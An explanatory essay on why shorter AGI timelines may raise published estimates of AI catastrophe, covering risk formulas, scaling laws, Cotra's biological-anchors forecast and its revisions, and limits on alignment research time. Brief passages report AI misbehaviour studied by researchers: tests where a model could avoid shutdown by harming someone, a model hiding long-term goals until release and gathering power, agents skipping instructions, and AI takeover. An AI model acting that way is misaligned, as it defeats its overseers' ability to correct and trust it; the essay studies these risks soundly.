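# Shorter AGI timelines and the rise in estimates of AI catastrophe

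## What is being estimated, and how can an arrival date change it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and how dangerous it would be. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could handle an unusually wide range of tasks. Over the following years, many forecasters began to expect AGI sooner, and many people published higher probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity.

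Shorter AGI timelines may have caused estimates of catastrophe to rise. If AGI comes sooner, more of the danger falls within the period a forecast covers, and people have less time to prepare. But the same evidence could also have separately shortened timelines and raised risk estimates, in which case the shorter timelines explain less of the rise than they seem to. Telling these explanations apart requires first checking what each published estimate measures, because they often measure different things.

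### Dates

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. A timeline gets shorter when probability moves towards earlier dates. People usually quote a single year, which leaves out most of the distribution. In *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI very soon. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he puts only 27% on arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance to a date after 2050.

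What people are forecasting is vague too. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but they can't tell exactly when they enter it. Some writers already count today's best systems as AGI. Ord prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ord uses the term for AI that is doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Ord's median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

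Small changes in definition can move a forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though one would expect similar answers to the two questions.

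### Catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so people can live through one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a 95% chance that if AI systems permanently took power away from practically all humans, this would be an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone died.

In conversation people tend to say "doom" instead, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Estimates can differ widely depending on which outcome is meant. Fortune (2023) reported on an interview with Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on language model alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend). Christiano put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at up to 50-50, and the chance of an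 AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%. Anyone who mistook the smaller number for an earlier estimate of the same risk would wrongly conclude that Christiano's estimate had risen steeply.

### Three kinds of estimate

A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some estimates have a deadline, like Carlsmith's figure of about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to over 10% a year later. Others have no end date. A third kind, conditional risk, is the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives, such as Christiano's 50-50. A forecaster can also state conditional risk for a particular arrival date, such as 2035.

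A person with one set of beliefs should give different numbers for the risk of catastrophe by a deadline, the risk at any time, and the risk if AGI is built. If catastrophe requires AGI, the risk by a deadline can't exceed the risk at any time, and neither can exceed the risk if AGI is built. Carlsmith warned readers that a later deadline, or assuming that the dangerous systems get built, would raise his estimate.

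Survey averages can be inconsistent with one another. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the average answer was 16.2% with no deadline and, as expected, lower (14.4%) within a hundred years. But when they told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, the extremely bad share averaged only 9%. This figure should have been the highest of the three because it assumes HLMI, but it was the lowest. The wording and the groups of respondents differed, and some people may think AI could destroy humanity without ever reaching HLMI. The median answer to all three questions was 5%, so the differences lie mostly among the people who gave high numbers. A gap of a few points between two published figures could easily come from the questionnaire.

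### The formula

Let a(t) be the chance that AGI arrives in year t, and r(t) the conditional risk if it arrives in that year. Then, for a deadline T:

P(catastrophe by T) = sum of a(t) × r(t) over every year t up to T

The estimate for the period up to T is a sum over the possible arrival years in that period. Each year contributes the chance that AGI arrives then, multiplied by r(t), the chance that things go wrong given arrival in that year. The estimate for any time also includes the years after T. Dividing that full sum by the chance that AGI ever arrives gives the conditional risk given arrival at some unspecified date, which is an average of r(t) weighted towards the likelier arrival years.

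The forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), did this calculation publicly in *Forecasting thread*. Lifland split the future into five periods and gave each a probability that AGI would arrive in it and a conditional risk, which ran from 65% for arrival before 2025 down to 45% for arrival after 2060. Multiplying the two numbers for each period and adding the results gives 50.45%, which matched Lifland's gut estimate of about 50%. If the sum includes only arrivals up to 2060, the same estimates give about 33%, because the other 17 points come from later arrivals.

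The formula assumes that catastrophe, if it comes at all, follows soon after AGI arrives. If that assumption is wrong, the formula could wrongly count an AGI that arrives in 2069 and destroys civilization in 2075 towards a 2070 estimate. There is a decent case for the assumption. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, borrows a distinction between state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which spike around a single event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence, AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, as a step risk. On this view, either catastrophe follows soon afterwards or the superintelligence is on humanity's side and can deal with the other dangers.

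In practice, AGI may not arrive all at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also models a single launch in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he concedes in a footnote that there may instead be a series of incremental advances and deployments. Ord suggested in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

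If there could be a long lag between AGI's arrival and catastrophe, a deadline estimate would respond differently to an earlier arrival date. The formula would need to replace r(t) with the chance that catastrophe happens between t and T. Moving an arrival from 2065 to 2035 would then raise a 2070 estimate, even though both dates fall before the deadline, because the catastrophe would have more time to unfold. Moving an arrival from 2072 to 2068 might hardly raise the estimate, because only two years would remain before the deadline.

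### What an earlier date does

With the simplification in place, a shorter timeline can raise a risk estimate in two ways.

The deadline effect is the rise in an estimate of catastrophe "by year X" that comes only from AGI being more likely to arrive before year X. It can occur even if the forecaster thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. Its size depends on how much of the probability of AGI's arrival moves from after the deadline to before it. A forecaster who was already 95% sure of AGI by 2070 has little probability left to move, however much earlier their median arrival date becomes.

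The preparation effect is the rise in conditional risk that comes from having less time to prepare before AGI arrives. It occurs only if r(t) slopes downwards, so that later arrivals are safer. Bostrom includes such a slope in his model by assuming that the chance of catastrophic failure at launch declines gradually as safety work advances. McAleese guessed that the risk would have been 50% if superintelligence had appeared in 2022, and that it falls by about one percentage point with each further year of alignment research. On that guess, the risk is 40% for an arrival in 2032 and 20% for one in 2052. Lifland's slope is gentler, dropping 20 percentage points from the earliest period to the latest. Neither set of figures is based on measurement, and both authors said how rough their figures were.

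People still act on the idea that a later arrival would be safer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. Kokotajlo and five others wrote the proposal. If r(t) were flat, waiting until 2040 would postpone the danger without reducing it, and if r(t) sloped upwards, waiting would increase it.

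### An invented example

This made-up example shows how the two effects combine. A forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070, with one fifth of that probability before 2040 and four fifths after. The forecaster's conditional risk is 20% for arrival before 2040, when there would be little preparation, and 10% for later arrival. The average conditional risk for arrival by 2070 is therefore 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, and the risk estimate by 2070 is 60% × 12% = 7.2%.

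The forecaster then shortens their timeline, raising the chance of arrival by 2070 to 90% and the share of those arrivals that come before 2040 to 70%. They still put the risk at 20% for an early arrival and 10% for a late one. The average conditional risk is now 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%, and the overall estimate is 90% × 17% = 15.3%. The change in dates alone has raised the estimate by 8.1 points, more than doubling it.

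To see where the 8.1 points come from, change one thing at a time:

- Raise the chance of arrival to 90% and leave the average conditional risk at 12%. The estimate becomes 10.8%, so the deadline effect is worth 3.6 points.
- Leave the chance of arrival at 60% and raise the average conditional risk to 17%. The estimate becomes 10.2%, so the preparation effect is worth 3.0 points.
- The remaining 1.5 points appear only when both change together, because the extra arrivals also carry the extra risk. No rule says which effect should get the credit for them.

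Earlier timelines affect an estimate with no deadline differently. Suppose the forecaster is also certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and puts the risk of catastrophe if it arrives after 2070 at 10% as well. The probability of catastrophe at any time then rises from 11.2% to 16.3%. All of that rise is preparation effect, because an arrival that moves from 2080 to 2060 was already counted. The conditional risk given that AGI arrives at some point rises by the same amount for the same reason. If the forecaster had put the conditional risk at 10% for every date, the estimate by 2070 would still have risen from 6% to 9%, but the estimate with no deadline and the conditional risk would both have stayed at 10%.

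A rise in someone's deadline estimate is weak evidence that they now think AGI is more dangerous. A rise in their conditional risk estimate is much stronger evidence, though it doesn't show whether having less time before AGI is the reason.

### The rival explanation

The invented forecaster changed their mind only about dates, but real people usually change their minds about AI because of something they have just seen. Someone who watches a new model do things its developers never trained it to do may decide that AGI is closer. They may also decide that developers understand their systems less well than they suggest, and that this would be a problem whether AGI came in 2035 or 2065. The second conclusion raises r(t) for every date, and would do so even if the person's timeline had not changed.

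Evidence of this sort affects both timelines and conditional risk, each separately. It can raise all three kinds of estimate, but it can also lower them, since a model that turns out to understand instructions well might make AGI look both nearer and safer.

Readers can't distinguish a common cause from a preparation effect using published totals alone. Suppose the invented forecaster had instead thought that the arrival date didn't affect conditional risk, and put that risk at 12% for every date. After a new model appears, they raise the chance of arrival by 2070 from 60% to 90%, and because the model's behaviour alarms them, they also raise the conditional risk to 17% for every date. Their estimate rises from 7.2% to 15.3%, as before. But the increase from 12% to 17% now comes from the model's behaviour rather than lost preparation time, so delaying AGI by a decade would not reverse it.

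To separate the two, we would need to ask the same person, before and after their timeline shortens, how likely catastrophe is if AGI arrives in, say, 2045. The question already fixes how long people have to prepare, so a shorter timeline can't by itself change the answer. If the answer rises, something else raised it. Few such pairs of answers exist. Lifland opened the 2022 thread by remarking that, to Lifland's knowledge, no earlier survey had asked how the risk varies with the arrival date. Most of the evidence is less direct, and we have to use it to estimate how much of the rise in risk estimates after 2020 came from the deadline effect, how much from the preparation effect, and how much from evidence that would have frightened people whatever their timelines.

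## How did GPT-3 and later models bring expected dates forward?

Before 2020, anyone estimating when AGI would arrive had to guess how many scientific discoveries were still missing and how long each would take. Nobody could count the missing discoveries, so a new result seldom gave forecasters a clear reason to change their dates. Research on language models then let them use the computing power that goes into training, which they could measure and project forward.

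### The scaling law

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. They score its errors with a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text or computing power, provided that neither of the other two was holding the model back. For computing power C, used as efficiently as possible, the curve was:

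L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is only 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

Using the fitted constant, the predicted loss after about 8.6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations of training is 2.66, which is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 14 equally likely options. Training with ten times as many operations lowers the predicted loss by 11%, to 2.37, which is equivalent to choosing from about 11.

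The curve was very regular, although the improvement looks small for the money. It held while computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million, and details of a model's design, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the top end, but noted that it must flatten eventually because the loss can't reach zero.

### What GPT-3 added

As the loss fell, the models also gained new abilities. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in that study, and OpenAI had changed little else about the design. When its prompt included two or three examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern without further training. Smaller models were much worse at this.

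Forecasters could now reason from computing power to a date:

1. More computing power reliably lowers the loss.
2. A lower loss tends to bring new abilities.
3. So some amount of computing power may be enough for AGI, even if nobody makes another major discovery.
4. The price of computing power, the amount companies spend on it and the efficiency of training methods all follow trends that people can measure.
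5. An estimate of the amount needed, combined with those trends, gives a date.

The third step accounts for most of the shortening in timelines. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 if bigger versions of current methods are enough, and 20% if they aren't. If the forecaster thinks it 30% likely that bigger versions are enough, the overall chance by 2050 is 38%. If the forecaster raises that 30% to 60% after GPT-3, the overall chance becomes 56%, with no change in the forecast for chips or spending.

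Belief in scaling can both shorten timelines and raise estimates of conditional risk, because if abilities come from size, developers can build a system without understanding how it works. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern methods as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from a simpler and "less interpretable" process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

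### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned this reasoning into a full forecast. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model. The estimate used four main inputs: the computing power needed with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, the price of computing power, and how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run.

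The first input was the hardest to estimate, because no one knows how much computing power a transformative model needs. Cotra used several quantities from biology as rough guides, or anchors. One was the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. For the more central anchors, which started from the human brain, Cotra set the model's size from estimates of how much computation a brain does, then used the scaling results to work out how much data a model of that size would need. According to the 2020 results, data had to grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. The computing power needed for training is proportional to size times data, so a model ten times larger would need about six times the data and about 63 times the computing power.

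The amount of computation needed for training also depended on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for roughly how long a model must work on a task before it gets feedback. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. Learning to run a research project might have a horizon of hours, days or longer, and each training example would then take far more computation. Cotra ran the calculation for horizons from seconds to years and took a weighted average over all the anchors.

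The other three inputs determine how much computation a developer can buy. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this figure would double about every two and a half years. She calculated the first year in which a developer could afford each possible requirement, then combined those years into a timeline using the weight she gave each requirement. She put an 80% probability on the premise that scaling up 2020 techniques by a large but not astronomical amount would produce a transformative model. Her median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

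Cotra did most of this work between May 2019 and July 2020, and GPT-3 came out a month before that period ended. The 2050 median therefore already reflects a good deal of confidence in scaling and doesn't show what people thought before GPT-3.

### Why Cotra moved to 2040

Two years later Cotra published a new personal forecast, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds. As Cotra noted, this implies that everything learned or worked out since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

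Cotra gave seven reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance. The first was that a less capable model would be enough. In the 2020 report, Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, Cotra thought the model would only need to automate most of the work of AI research. Suppose human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first build AI systems that make their field ten times faster, the ten years shrink to one.

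The second reason followed from the first. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which would require training on long and expensive tasks. A model that only had to speed up AI research could do without this, because it could work on code, which is plentiful and quick to check. Third, Cotra gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough. Even the short-horizon version of the 2020 calculation had assumed horizons averaging about 32 seconds, compared with about one second for a pure language model.

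Cotra's fourth reason was that the original report had only extended past trends in hardware and algorithms. If AI products make money, investment in research should rise above the trend, and AI systems may begin to do some of that research. The fifth was that deep learning had gone two more years without stalling. The sixth was that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than professional forecasters predicted, though Cotra hadn't followed this closely and wasn't sure how much weight to give it. The last was that the 2020 figure for operations per dollar had been too low by a factor of nearly ten, which is equivalent to about eight years of the price falls that Cotra projected.

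Cotra also saw some evidence for later dates, but thought it much weaker. Language models had found fewer commercial uses than expected. DeepMind's new scaling study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, found that data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger needs 100 times the computing power rather than 63 times. This finding pushed the forecast later only because Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and some readers found it odd that a better training method should delay AGI. A forecaster who instead fixes a target loss should conclude that AGI is nearer, because the new method reaches the same loss with less computing power.

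Only the fifth and sixth of Cotra's reasons concern how well AI had been doing. The most important ones came from rethinking what counts as transformative and how a developer might get there. So Cotra did not simply see an alarming model and revise both the timeline and the risk of catastrophe. The first reason does link the two, though, because AI that speeds up AI research could also make takeoff (the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it) faster and more dangerous.

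Cotra's revision also raised the chance of arrival by 2036 by 20 percentage points, but the chance by 2050 rose only from about 50% to 60%. If the risk conditional on arrival stayed the same, the new dates would more than double the estimated risk by 2036 but raise the estimated risk by 2050 by only a fifth.

Cotra also described personal pressures in both directions. A large revision would make the earlier forecast look less reasonable, which was a motive for changing it too little. But most of Cotra's friends and colleagues already believed in short timelines, and many had built careers on AI risk. Cotra heard constant criticism for expecting AI too late and hardly any for expecting it too early.

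### The number that was wrong

The 2040 median now looks late as well. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the original report's error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The later figure was about 200%, which means that developers could train an equally good model with a third of the computing power needed a year earlier.

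Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for something that no one has built yet. Later work suggested instead that efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where people have already found the simple gains, and much faster at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged that the efficiency assumption was the input that had received the least attention.

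Smaller errors also made the projected growth too slow. Overall, Cotra's model and a 2023 update by the researcher Tom Davidson projected that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's version in 2025, replaced its growth rates with the measured ones, which moved the projected arrival of AGI from 2043 to 2030.

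A large part of the move to earlier dates therefore corrected a bad estimate of a trend that was already under way. The correction is not new evidence about how hard AI is to control, but it does mean that researchers have less time than they thought, and the preparation effect depends on that.

### Objections to extending the curves

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model came down to an assumption that computing power would keep getting cheaper until there was enough for almost any method, however wasteful. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast depends on background conditions, and that the model was still useful because it turned this condition into a date. It finds more merit in nostalgebraist's side remark that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous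 behaviour, objected that Cotra had used fixed values for uncertain trends, which made the forecast too confident. He seems to have been right, since the original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

Other critics expected training data to run out. One reader of the 2022 update compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of publicly available text with the 22 trillion data points that the median transformative model would need. The reader acknowledged that developers could also use audio and video, or accept less efficient training. Another commenter expected researchers to find ways around the shortage now that it had become a bottleneck. Language models have kept improving at prediction since then. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites OpenAI's own measurements as evidence that pre-training, the first stage of training,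 still improves models.

Money and chips could run short too. Cotra expected that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on a training run and would struggle to keep raising the amount. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, doubt that computing power will keep growing at its present rate even until 2030. In their model, spending on computing power also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so a slowdown in computing power would slow algorithmic progress as well. They assume that AI won't quickly improve its own software without more chips, so their argument will be less convincing to anyone who expects that it will.

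Cotra's original model left out events that might interrupt normal research, such as a deliberate slowdown. A critic of the 2022 update pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored this possibility would look bad in hindsight. Supporters of short timelines replied that governments would react too late or would want the technology for themselves. Many forecasts, both old and new, are estimates of when AGI will arrive if nobody tries to stop it.

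Some objectors thought Cotra's dates were too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years about AI that rapidly improves itself, didn't trust comparisons with the brain. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better method first, which would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method has appeared and the scaling curves have mostly held, but Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late.

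### People who already expected AGI soon

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on GPT-3, and people who reasoned as he did had less to learn from it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had been predicting since 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029, based on the falling price of computing power. A large model that worked was roughly what he had expected from that trend.

If dates alone drive risk estimates, people whose dates barely moved after 2020 should have barely changed their risk estimates either. If they grew more worried anyway, something else must have been responsible. Kurzweil also shows that an early date doesn't by itself make someone a pessimist, as he has long been among the best-known optimists about AI.

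### Dates that moved both ways

Forecasts since 2025 have moved both earlier and later. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, forecasts when AI could fully automate AI research and development, a narrower target than AGI. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave this a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) lowered these figures to about 15% and 45%.

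Greenblatt's reasoning used the "time horizon", the AI evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability had historically doubled about every 210 days, and in 2025 it was doubling about every 135. Greenblatt had thought even faster progress quite possible, but now expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which put 80% reliability on month-long tasks about four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days. Developers would then probably need more than another year to automate research engineering, and three months to a year and a half after that to automate the rest of AI research, which Greenblatt thought left too little time for arrival before 2029.

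By early 2026 Greenblatt had reversed course. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, double the earlier figure for effectively the same date. Several new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had performed better than Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt also expected developers to use much more computing power for training that year, and thought better supporting software would get more out of existing models.

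Greenblatt had tested this on two very large software projects, where AI agents did work that would have taken people between three and 12 months, with little human help. The agents could write tests for their own code and keep fixing it until it passed, so individual mistakes seldom mattered. Greenblatt now thought the time horizon was about 20 times longer on tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas than on METR's tasks, having earlier expected it to be four times longer.

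The agents did less well on a hard AI research problem, where they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and Greenblatt thought this judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. This is a reason to doubt that success in software will carry over quickly to research.

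The agents also often skipped parts of their instructions or stopped before finishing. Greenblatt counted some of this as a mundane kind of misalignment. The experiments therefore gave evidence about both AGI timelines and whether AI systems do what their users intend.

Greenblatt also reported newer medians from Cotra for milestones based on "parity", the point at which an organization would do better to dismiss all its human staff in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's median was early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in the wider work of producing AI, including chips and factories. The 2022 forecast was for transformative AI, which is a different milestone, so the gap between 2032 and 2040 doesn't measure exactly how far Cotra moved.

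### What the measurements show

Individual benchmarks are a poor guide to long trends because models soon reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to avoid this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on this index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time developers began to rely on reinforcement learning to build models that reason at length before answering. In this later stage of training, a model tries tasks and learns from the results.

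The original scaling law doesn't cover this stage, because it describes the loss in the first stage, pretraining. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more useful. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since February 2026 it has been falling about seven times as fast as before. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says its sample is small.

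Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The figures he released show how much reinforcement learning can add. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower.

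Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-3 took about 10^23, so these models used at most about a thousand times as many. On the 2020 curve, that increase alone would cut the loss by less than a third. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress even if training runs stay fairly small.

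Estimates of how fast algorithms improve depend on what they measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the standard estimate, that the pretraining needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the fall at about sixfold. The MIRI post gets 16-fold to 60-fold by including later training and tracking the model that reaches each level with the least training. That range mostly describes how quickly others catch up with existing abilities, so it should not be used to estimate when the first AGI will arrive. Even the lowest of these rates is far above the 30% a year in Cotra's original model.

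AI may now be speeding up the search for better algorithms, as Cotra expected in 2022. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes a METR study of this at Anthropic, which found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check these findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

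The blogger nostalgebraist has a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have got its gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a November 2026 addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance were compounding, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as it originally did, but it isn't.

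Many forecasters nonetheless moved their dates within days of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. If nostalgebraist is right, progress could continue at its new pace without accelerating further, and dates that depend on AI making AI research ever faster would be too early.

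## Why would less time for alignment research raise the risk?

A forecaster who moves the expected date of AGI from 2050 to 2032 has also taken 18 years away from alignment research. Whether this should worry them depends on three premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align AI that is much smarter than people.
2. Finding out takes calendar time, which extra staff and money can only partly replace.
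3. Developers will build AGI once they can, even if nobody has found out.

If all three are true, an earlier AGI will arrive when the solution to alignment is less complete, and the conditional risk r(t) will be higher for early arrival dates than for late ones. If any of them is false, most of the preparation effect from alignment research disappears.

### Has anyone solved alignment?

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI. Developers relied largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, so OpenAI expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than the people supervising them.

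Models have become better behaved since then. Jan Leike, who wrote the announcement with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, now works on alignment at Anthropic. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes tests in which one AI system puts another into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming someone, and a third system grades what happens. Anthropic's models from late 2025 did far better on these tests than its models from May 2025, and fairly simple additions to the training data had a large effect. But people can still understand what these models produce, and Leike writes that nobody has solved the harder problem of aligning systems whose work people can't follow. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers a similar view, presented as intuition, that models have become better aligned as they have become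 more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers haven't reached the hard parts yet. He is most concerned about training models on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. Such training could reward a model for gathering money and power, and a model with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well until its developers released it. At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20 to 25%. Almost two years later, developers had done little training of this kind, so their success with current models is weak evidence about how it would go.

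Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment could be, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo moon programme, to settling P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Extra years matter most in the middle of the scale. If alignment is like building a steam engine, developers can probably fix each fault as it appears, even with AGI a few years away. If it is like settling P versus NP, another 20 years may not be enough. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, and in that case an earlier AGI date could do a lot of damage.

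### Work that can't be shared out

Funders can pay for more researchers, but some research won't go much faster however many people join. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares calls this work serial, as opposed to parallel work, which people can split up and do at the same time. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, which has long warned about AI risk.

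In a toy model from Soares, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take five years each, which a large enough field could work on all at once. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the field gets all 900 person-years of parallel work in return.

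Alignment research can also fall short when the field doubles in size but has half as long. Suppose a solution needs 12 years of theory, with five people working through it step by step, and 340 person-years of experiments that any number of researchers can divide among themselves. That makes 400 person-years in all, which is exactly what a field of 20 people can do in 20 years. If AGI is instead ten years away and the field doubles to 40 people, it still has 400 person-years, but the theory will be two years short when AGI arrives. Hiring another 400 people would not finish the theory in time, because its steps have to be done in order.

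Most research is less rigid than this. A bigger field usually gets more done, but its members duplicate one another's work and spend more time coordinating. If doubling the field raises its yearly output by only 40%, then twice as many people with half the time will do 70% of the work the original field would have done in the full time. At that rate, the field would have to grow about fourfold to make up for losing half its years.

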